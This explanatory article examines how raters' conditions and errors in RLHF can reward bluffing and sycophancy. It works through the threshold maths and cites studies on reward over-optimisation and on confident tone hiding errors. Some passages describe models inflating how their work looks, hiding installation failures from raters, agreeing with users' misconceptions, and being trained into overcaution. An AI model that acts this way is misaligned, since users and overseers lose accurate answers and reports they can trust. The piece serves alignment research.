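# How the working conditions of human raters affect the honesty of AI models trained on their feedback

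## How do human ratings train a model, and what counts as bluffing?

Raters are people, usually paid, who compare, grade or correct AI models' answers. Developers use these judgments to train the models, traditionally through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a model to produce answers that get high scores from a second model, which predicts human ratings. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release.

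Raters' working conditions may affect the ratings they give. A rater with two minutes per task, or with no background in the subject, may approve an answer that sounds right but is wrong. If raters do this often enough, training could teach models to bluff, which means giving a confident answer where an honest one would admit error, doubt or ignorance.

### From one rating to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text, which does not yet make it an assistant. Lambert gave a model at this stage, the "base" version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Developers therefore train the model on example answers until it responds to questions in the expected form. Human ratings usually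 come after that.

Suppose a user asks for a published study on whether naps improve memory in people over seventy. The developer has the model answer twice. One answer gives two authors, a journal and a year for a paper that does not exist. The other is "I don't know". A rater reads both and picks the one they prefer, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write this record as $(x, y_1, y_2, Z)$: a prompt, two answers, and a 1 or 0 for the rater's choice. The record does not include whether either answer was true. Lambert points out that one answer is labeled "chosen" even when both are wrong.

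The developer collects many thousands of these labels and fits a reward model to them. A reward model is a second model, often built from the first, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual way to connect that number to the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. In words, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. In symbols, with $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

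$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which is done by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over the chosen answers. If raters pick the invented citation over "I don't know" in seven out of ten such comparisons, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points in favour of the invented citation.

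In the last step, the original model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A model can learn to exploit flaws in how the score measures quality, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's wording moves away from the original's. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the same labeled pairs. In the standard version, people don't rate the new answers, so raters' habits affect this step only through the reward model, whose scores may reflect those habits even on subjects the raters never saw.

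### Who does the rating

The historical example is InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models from 2022 whose training recipe Lambert treats as canonical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a vendor (a company that recruits and manages raters for AI developers). A screening test checked, among other things, how well candidates' rankings matched the researchers' own. The contractors wrote example answers and then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers and so produced 6 to 36 pairs.

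These ratings were noisy even with a small and carefully chosen team. Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed about 73% of the time, and the researchers had only one person label most comparisons to save money. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when labelling training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluation. A contractor who preferred a useful-looking answer to a more accurate one may therefore have been following instructions, so a developer can get labels that favour false answers without any rater making a mistake.

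The InstructGPT contractors seem to have been fairly content. In an anonymous survey, about nine in ten said they were paid fairly and nobody disagreed, though only 19 people answered. They could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

Larger operations put more distance between developers and raters. In Lambert's account, a developer signs a contract with a vendor, the two agree on a long document of instructions, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. A small contract might run for six weeks and cost around half a million dollars, and the developer expects to throw out much of the early batches. The vendor finds the raters, sometimes through another company.

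凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes this chain from a rater's position. A writer under the pseudonym Katya answered an advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles, which led her to the vendor Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. Managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced its cancellation. On a Sunday evening, she received another offer, to grade chatbot conversations, with an induction call 45 minutes after signing. Having just lost one job without warning, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

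One worker's story cannot show how common such conditions are, but similar complaints appear in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The report is organised around complaints about low wages, waiting for work, unpaid training time, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure.

The work has changed since 2022. According to 凤凰网, the industry began to worry more than a year ago that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Developers tried to build similar tests for other fields, and they now pay professionals to write rubrics, lists of criteria that a person or a model can use to grade an answer. On Katya's first project, she and several hundred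 others spent hours on each task, writing prompts, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made the answers ideal. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) covers the same market, in which start-ups pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to models. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the recruits include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who need a second income, and recent holders of advanced degrees.

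Models also do some of the rating. In AI feedback, a model chooses between two answers or grades one against a rubric. Lambert says a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and an AI label less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but share systematic biases. For mathematics and code, developers often reward a model simply for passing an automatic check.

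Human raters still have a role in training. Lambert finds that leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, although the mix of human and AI labels behind the newest models is not public. Schwartz (2026), citing reporting by the technology outlet 404 Media, notes in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that OpenAI still uses human trainers to test and improve ChatGPT. Human preference labels are therefore one of several influences on a current model.

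### What counts as bluffing

A model bluffs when it confidently gives a wrong or unsupported answer instead of admitting error, doubt or ignorance. The invented study on naps is a bluff. The model would have been hedging if it had given the same authors and year but added that it was unsure whether the paper existed. The citation would still be false, but the user would know to check it. Saying only "I don't know" is abstaining, which gives the user no claim to check or be misled by.

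*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff on written exams, giving plausible answers they have little confidence in because a blank earns nothing. The paper reports that three popular chatbots, when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for his birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts.

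The birthday test also helps separate a bluff from an honest mistake. If the texts a model learned from consistently give the wrong year for a real paper, the model will repeat that year every time and may have no uncertainty to report. An answer that changes each time someone asks was based on little knowledge. Outsiders can't always tell the two apart this easily. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they could not measure honesty directly, since that would mean comparing what a model states with what it "believes", so they measured whether its statements were true instead.

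Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If a user insists that a made-up nap study exists and the model goes along, the falsehood comes from the user and the model's fault is in agreeing. Sycophancy can overlap with bluffing, as when a model invents a citation to support what the user already thinks. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the wording of an answer may not be enough to identify its cause. A model might use the same sentence to tell a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it because the model lacks the facts and produces something plausible, because training rewarded agreement, or because the model has some goal that the user's belief would serve.

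Only the last case is deliberate deception, for which Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the listener as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose its words for that reason. A system can bluff or cause harm without meeting any of these conditions. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of early poker-playing computers, which cost gamblers money regardless of what went on inside them.

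*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of several language models, found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of the time) than when they were right (11.1%), but readers could not safely treat an unhedged answer as correct, since 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong. Some of the unhedged wrong answers will have been honest mistakes, so the 75.3% figure is not a rate of bluffing.

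### From working conditions to model behaviour

The idea that bad working conditions make models bluff combines three claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

If working conditions cause rating errors, then pay, time limits, country or expertise should change how often raters approve wrong answers. Liu and colleagues name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common reasons for poor labels, and they model a careless label as a coin flip. They add that the company buying the labels cannot directly see how much care went into them. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that time pressure encourages snap judgments. These are reasons to expect an effect, but measuring it takes an experiment in which raters work under different conditions on answers whose accuracy the researchers already know.

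Rating errors may also change what training rewards. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that reward models may learn accidental features of the rating process instead of human values. These errors would encourage bluffing only if they raised the scores of confident falsehoods relative to honest doubt. Raters who choose at random between the invented citation and "I don't know", for example, favour neither.

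The remaining claim is that the reward makes the trained model bluff more than it otherwise would. A reward model can favour confident errors without the finished model bluffing much more, for instance because the penalty on drift or some other part of training limits the effect. Training on ratings can also make a model invent less. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from.

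Evidence for one of these links therefore does not establish the next. An experiment showing that hurried raters miss more errors does not by itself show how their labels affect the model trained on them, and a model that bluffs after RLHF could have learned to do so from well-paid raters with plenty of time. No published study seems to have varied a working condition and then measured the honesty of the resulting model. Limited access to data may be part of the reason, since Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

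Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward "epistemic humility". They suspect that raters therefore favoured answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference, which made InstructGPT too cautious. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, for example, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

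## Why might raters' mistakes teach a model to bluff instead of averaging out?

InstructGPT's raters seem to have made it too cautious, but other raters could make a model overconfident. The result depends on how often raters catch wrong answers and how they rate admissions of ignorance.

### When guessing pays

The numbers in this example are invented, to illustrate the mechanism. A model faces questions it usually cannot answer. It can guess confidently or say "I don't know". A rater approves or rejects each answer, and training makes the more often approved kind of answer more common. Three quantities matter:

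- $p$, the chance that a guess is right
- $d$, the detection rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that the rater recognises as wrong
- $h$, the chance that the rater approves "I don't know"

Assume that the rater approves every right answer and every wrong answer that slips past. A guess then fails only if it is wrong and the rater notices, so its chance of approval is $1 - (1-p)d$. Bluffing pays when this is greater than $h$, which happens when

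$$d < \frac{1-h}{1-p}$$

If 20% of the model's guesses are right ($p = 0.2$) and raters approve 50% of its honest answers ($h = 0.5$), bluffing earns more approval than honesty when raters catch fewer than 62.5% of wrong answers. Raters who catch 70% approve 44% of guesses, which is less than the 50% for honest answers. Raters who catch 40% approve 68% of guesses, so bluffing earns more approval even though four out of five guesses are still wrong.

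Raters who catch more than half of errors can still encourage bluffing. If they catch 60% of errors, guesses win approval 52% of the time, because raters approve the wrong guesses they miss as well as the occasional correct one. "I don't know" contains no factual error, so it gains nothing when raters overlook errors.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (*Rate or Fate?*, 2026) derived a similar boundary for models trained against imperfect automatic checkers. They subtract the rate at which a checker approves bad answers from the rate at which it approves good ones. If the difference is positive, training makes good answers more common, and if it is negative, bad answers come to dominate. If "I don't know" counts as the good answer and a wrong guess as the bad one, the difference is $h - (1-d)$, which gives the same threshold as above when guesses are never right. Rad and colleagues also trained a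 small language model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose attentive raters prefer a bluff to "I don't know" in 30% of comparisons. If 40% of the raters start clicking at random, the bluff wins $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 38\%$ of comparisons. The honest answer still wins most of them, but its lead in reward-model points shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. The developer needs more labels to measure the smaller lead precisely, but random clicking doesn't reverse it. Even if 90% of raters clicked at random, the bluff would win only 48% of comparisons.

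Now suppose the same 40% pick whichever answer sounds more confident. The bluff's share becomes $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.58$, so the reward model learns to score it higher. The result would reverse if just 29% of raters used this shortcut. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only measure the wrong preference more precisely.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by training language models on arithmetic with an automatic checker whose mistakes they controlled. When the checker made random mistakes, such as approving 20% or 50% of wrong answers, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. The results were worse when the checker approved any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its normal level. When it was "python", the models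 began writing imitation computer code with made-up outputs, and accuracy collapsed. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies of such errors, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage. In one comparison, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. When the researchers halved this range by keeping only one side of it, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up less accurate. For the rewarded words, the damage depended mostly on how often the associated behaviour appeared before training and whether it helped or hurt at the real task. A confident tone is common in model answers and easy to produce, so a model can probably learn to exploit a rater's weakness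 for it.

However, random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one model scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% when none were flipped. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Systematic errors are not always disastrous either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines software tests that accept too many wrong programs but still separate right from wrong on average. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, training on such tests should not make wrong answers take over. But tests that work on average can still fail on particular tasks. The study found that three unrelated models already produced the same wrong outputs before training, and the weak tests then rewarded those outputs.

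These experiments used automatic checkers, whose mistakes may be more regular than people's. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) comes closer to human ratings. The researchers trained reward models on data in which each question had three biased responses for every unbiased one. Standard reward models were correct about 1.7% of the time on one dataset and 9–10% on another. A version that adjusted for the bias was correct 67.6% and 49.2% of the time.

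### Majority votes

A developer can ask several raters to judge the same answer and go with the majority. If three raters each catch 70% of wrong answers and err independently, the majority catches 78.4%:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If each rater catches only 40%, the same calculation gives 35.2%, so the vote makes detection worse. With eleven such raters, the majority catches only about 25%, because voting strengthens whichever tendency most raters already have.

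Between these cases, voting can change what the model learns. In the example above, a single rater who catches 60% of wrong answers rewards bluffing more than honesty. A majority vote of three such raters catches 64.8%, just above the 62.5% threshold, so honesty earns more reward than bluffing.

Voting also helps less when raters tend to make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate the loss with a standard formula from survey statistics. If raters work in groups of $n$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgments within a group, then $N$ raters provide as much independent information as

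$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they count as only about 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the figure only illustrates the effect of a modest correlation. Replacing people with models does not remove the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

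### How training enlarges a preference

A preference shared by raters can become stronger in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They start from the ideal result of RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by a factor that grows with its reward $r$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

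$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, $Z_x(\beta)$ does the rescaling and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. A strong penalty means a small $\beta$.

Training can turn a moderate preference among raters into near-constant behavior by the model. In the earlier example, raters preferred an invented citation to "I don't know" in seven out of ten comparisons, which gave the citation a lead of 0.85 points. If the original model gives each answer half the time, the trained model invents the citation 70% of the time at $\beta = 1$, the same rate at which raters chose it, and 93% of the time at $\beta = 3$.

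Shapira and colleagues' general result covers any behaviour that can be scored. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The change in how often the model shows it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left(g,\ e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

The behaviour becomes more common if it tends to appear in the answers that training weights most heavily (the covariance condition). When optimisation is weak, this reduces to the mean-gap condition, under which the behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't.

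Stronger optimisation can increase bluffing even when bluffs score lower on average than honest answers. Suppose every honest answer scores 1 point, while 90% of bluffs score 0 and the other 10% are so convincing that they score 5. The average bluff then scores 0.5. If the original model bluffs half the time, weak optimisation ($\beta = 0.1$) reduces bluffing slightly, to 49%. Stronger optimisation ($\beta = 1$) raises it to 85%, because it heavily favours the few convincing bluffs.

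Shapira and colleagues then trace the average reward gap to the raters' preferences. They pair every answer that shows the behaviour with every one that doesn't, convert the raters' preference in each pair into log-odds, and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, the reward gap favours the behaviour exactly when this average is positive. If the model fits imperfectly, the average must also outweigh the error.

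A bluff can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average than honest answers. Suppose raters choose the bluff 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is obviously false. The bluff wins 54% of all choices, but its average log-odds of being chosen are slightly negative, because the near-unanimous rejection in one pairing outweighs the mild preference in the other nine.

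To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicted.

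The experiment measured agreement with users and did not vary the raters' working conditions, so it supports only the link from reward to sycophantic behaviour. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Shapira and colleagues do suggest that how the work is organised might matter. They conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, since a rater who shares the prompt's misconception may prefer answers that confirm it.

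They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing the behaviour, which is to subtract points from every answer that shows it. In the citation example, the invented citation would lose 0.85 points. To do the same for bluffs in general, a developer would need a reliable way to detect them, which the raters in the example lack.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Attentive raters can make shared mistakes too, if they all lack the same information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what a model did. Such a rater estimates what probably happened and judges the work on that basis. If $s$ is what really happened, $O(s)$ is what the rater sees and $G$ is the true value of the work, standard RLHF learns to reward

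$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

where $B$ describes the rater's beliefs about what happened. In other words, training rewards work for how good it looks to the rater.

In one paper's main example, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log of the results. The agent can attempt the second installation normally, skip it, or attempt it with a setting that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will treat the missing entry as harmless. Hiding errors then becomes the best strategy, because a success earns credit and a failure goes unnoticed. A confident guess has the same advantage when raters miss errors. In simulations, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing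 normally at exactly the level of rater suspicion that the theory predicted.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A rater who doubts that silence means success will reward an agent for filling the log with unnecessary detail, even though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole hour-long meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan.

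They call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if ratings based on a partial view lead training away from the truly best behaviour, the resulting behaviour must involve at least one of the two. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The result also extends to direct preference optimization. Deceptive inflation does not require intent, because it is defined by how far the rater overestimates the work and whether the model scores better as a result.

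A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where standard RLHF had failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because the ratings did not contain enough information to show that hiding was worse. Real raters' beliefs are harder to know and differ from person to person.

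Lang and colleagues point out that as models take on more complex tasks, checking all of a model's work takes longer. Under a strict time limit, even a conscientious rater could therefore see only part of what the model did, despite having access to the full record.

### Stress that raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could themselves cause a shared bias. Prolonged stress might change which answers raters prefer, and raters who work for the same vendor under the same pressures might shift in the same direction. Their hypothesis is not backed by any measurements of stressed raters' preferences, and the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

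Their calculation starts with the chance $p_0$ that an unstressed rater prefers one answer to another. If stressed raters provide a fraction $f$ of the labels, and stress changes their chance of preferring that answer by $\delta$, the overall preference becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose 20% of labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one of two answers. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model turns this into a reward gap of $\Delta r = \ln(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12 points. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{\Delta r / \lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The odds rise by about 13% with a strong penalty ($\lambda = 1$) and more than triple with a weak one ($\lambda = 0.1$).

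The size of the shift does not depend on whether raters' judgments are correlated. Correlation makes the shift harder to measure precisely, but independent raters would still pass it on to the model if stress affected them in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect stressed raters to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support; they do not predict that these raters would reward bluffing. The same equations would apply if stress made confident answers more attractive, but stress might instead make raters more suspicious of confident answers, in which case $\delta$ would be negative.

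They make five predictions:

1. The longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Models trained on their ratings show this style most strongly when users are in distress, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotionally charged prompts.
4. Affected models offer more validation before suggesting help or practical steps.
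5. In borderline cases, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it would require private company data. To test the others, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times, and software would measure features such as how early validation appears in the answer.

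Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. They present the pilot only as a test of their measurements. It could not show how stress affects human raters, because OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used in Tülu's training.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A language model trained too hard for a high score can exploit flaws in the reward model, even when every label used to train the reward model is right by definition. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, then trained language models to score well on the smaller models.

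At first both scores rose. Eventually the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ here measures how far the trained model has moved from the original (the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence), and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Further training makes the answers worse by the gold standard even as the score used in training goes up.

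Random error alone would not normally produce this decline. Gao and colleagues considered a simple case in which the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise. Choosing high-scoring answers then partly selects for noise that happened to raise the score, so true quality rises more slowly than the score. If quality and noise vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real, but quality never falls under these assumptions. They think the decline happens mainly because training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

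More labels help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the safe amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that only about doubles the logarithm. The pattern persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when they added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels.

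The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality and finds that the same type of curve describes direct preference optimization and related methods.

All these experiments treat a model's judgments as the truth. Gao and colleagues note that this leaves out a second source of error, in which raters choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Bluffing that comes from raters' mistakes is an error of this second kind. The reward model may accurately reproduce the raters' choices, including the mistaken ones, so bluffing can increase from the start of training instead of appearing only after the peak.

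### If the penalty is strong or honesty is well rated

A strong penalty for moving away from the original model limits how far raters' errors can change it. The table applies Shapira and colleagues' formula to the invented citation, again with a lead of 0.85 points.

| Bluffing before training | After weak optimisation ($\beta = 0.1$) | After moderate optimisation ($\beta = 1$) | After strong optimisation ($\beta = 3$) |
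|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 52% | 70% | 93% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% | 59% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 11% |

A model that rarely bluffs to begin with is also harder to corrupt. But the penalty holds back everything the ratings teach, good or bad, so a model that already bluffs often will stay close to that habit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, in that it did not improve the gold score a model could reach at a given distance from the original. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

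The more often raters approve honest "I don't know" answers, the fewer wrong guesses they need to catch for honesty to earn more approval than guessing. In the first example, raters approved half of all "I don't know" answers and had to catch more than 62.5% of wrong guesses. If they approve 80%, they need to catch only a little more than 25%, so even raters who miss most errors can favour honesty. If they approve only 20%, they must catch every wrong guess just to make the two strategies equal. If they never approve "I don't know", guessing earns more approval as long as it is sometimes right. Kalai and colleagues' exam students face the same incentive because they earn nothing for a blank.

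Rewarding "I don't know" too generously can also lead a model to withhold many answers that are probably correct. If raters approve "I don't know" 80% of the time and catch 70% of wrong answers, a model earns more approval by saying it unless its answer has at least a 71% chance of being right.

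## What do raters reward when they cannot check an answer?

Whether bluffing raises a model's ratings depends on how many wrong answers raters catch and how they treat expressions of doubt. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured something close to both. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and showed them news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by several language models. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests.

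The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which are easier to spot.

Raters penalised refusals, which suggests that they would seldom approve "I don't know", but these tasks are a poor test of that. There is seldom a good reason to refuse to summarise a news article that has been provided, so raters were right to mark most refusals down.

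### How a confident tone hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models instructions about tone. One told them to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Raters saw only the answers. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate how many answers really contained factual errors. The table leaves out refusals, and its last column is calculated as if every error the raters reported was real.

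| Instruction to the model | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which researchers found one | Implied detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers counted about half as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, but raters reported errors in the cautious answers three times as often. All three detection rates are below the 62.5% that raters needed to make honesty the better strategy in the earlier invented example.

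Raters also gave the cautious answers the lowest overall scores. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 across all the answers, although this may be because good answers sounded more assertive. Sounding unsure could therefore lower a model's scores in two ways, because raters like the answer less and notice more of its mistakes.

The exact detection rates are uncertain because the researchers checked only 300 answers for each kind of error, across five styles, and acknowledge that their own judgments were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But the gap between the assertive and cautious answers is large.

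These raters could have checked the facts. Their instructions were to use Wikipedia or Google, and their median pay was above £13 an hour. The study does not report how many of them looked anything up.

Some raters seem to have judged accuracy from a general impression. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. If a bad impression caused this, a good impression may also make an answer seem more accurate.

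### Raters penalise doubt without rewarding emphasis

A model can sound confident by expressing certainty or just by not expressing doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested these separately. Asked for the capital of Mauritania, a model might answer plainly ("It's Nouakchott"), emphatically ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") or with a hedge ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott").

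The researchers gave a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". On average, it scored plain openings at 4.03, emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at -1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain opening would beat an emphatic one about 96% of the time and a hedged one more than 99% of the time. The openings named no city, so the reward model was responding to tone alone. However, unfinished answers are unusual inputs, so these scores may exaggerate how strongly it responds to tone in complete answers.

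The preference labels behind this reward model show a much milder pattern, with a slight bias against hedging and none in favor of emphatic wording. Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets used to train the model, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, and emphatic wording appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged answers won 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Plain answers won 9% more often than emphatic ones.

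This matters for honesty because readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In another part of the study, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities with the opening words of an AI's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90% of the answers that began with a hedge.

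A model can therefore bluff without claiming to be certain. For example, it can invent a study on naps and give the authors and year without saying that it is unsure whether the paper exists. A developer who looked only for exaggerated claims of certainty would miss this.

Raters who seemed to dislike hedging may sometimes have been choosing the more accurate answer, though. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine language models on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for emphatic ones.

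### The same answer with more confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ruled out that explanation for reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by comparing each answer with itself. They used RewardBench, a standard test that has a better and a worse answer for each prompt. They made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score to the end of each copy, between 7 and 10 on one and between 0 and 3 on the other.

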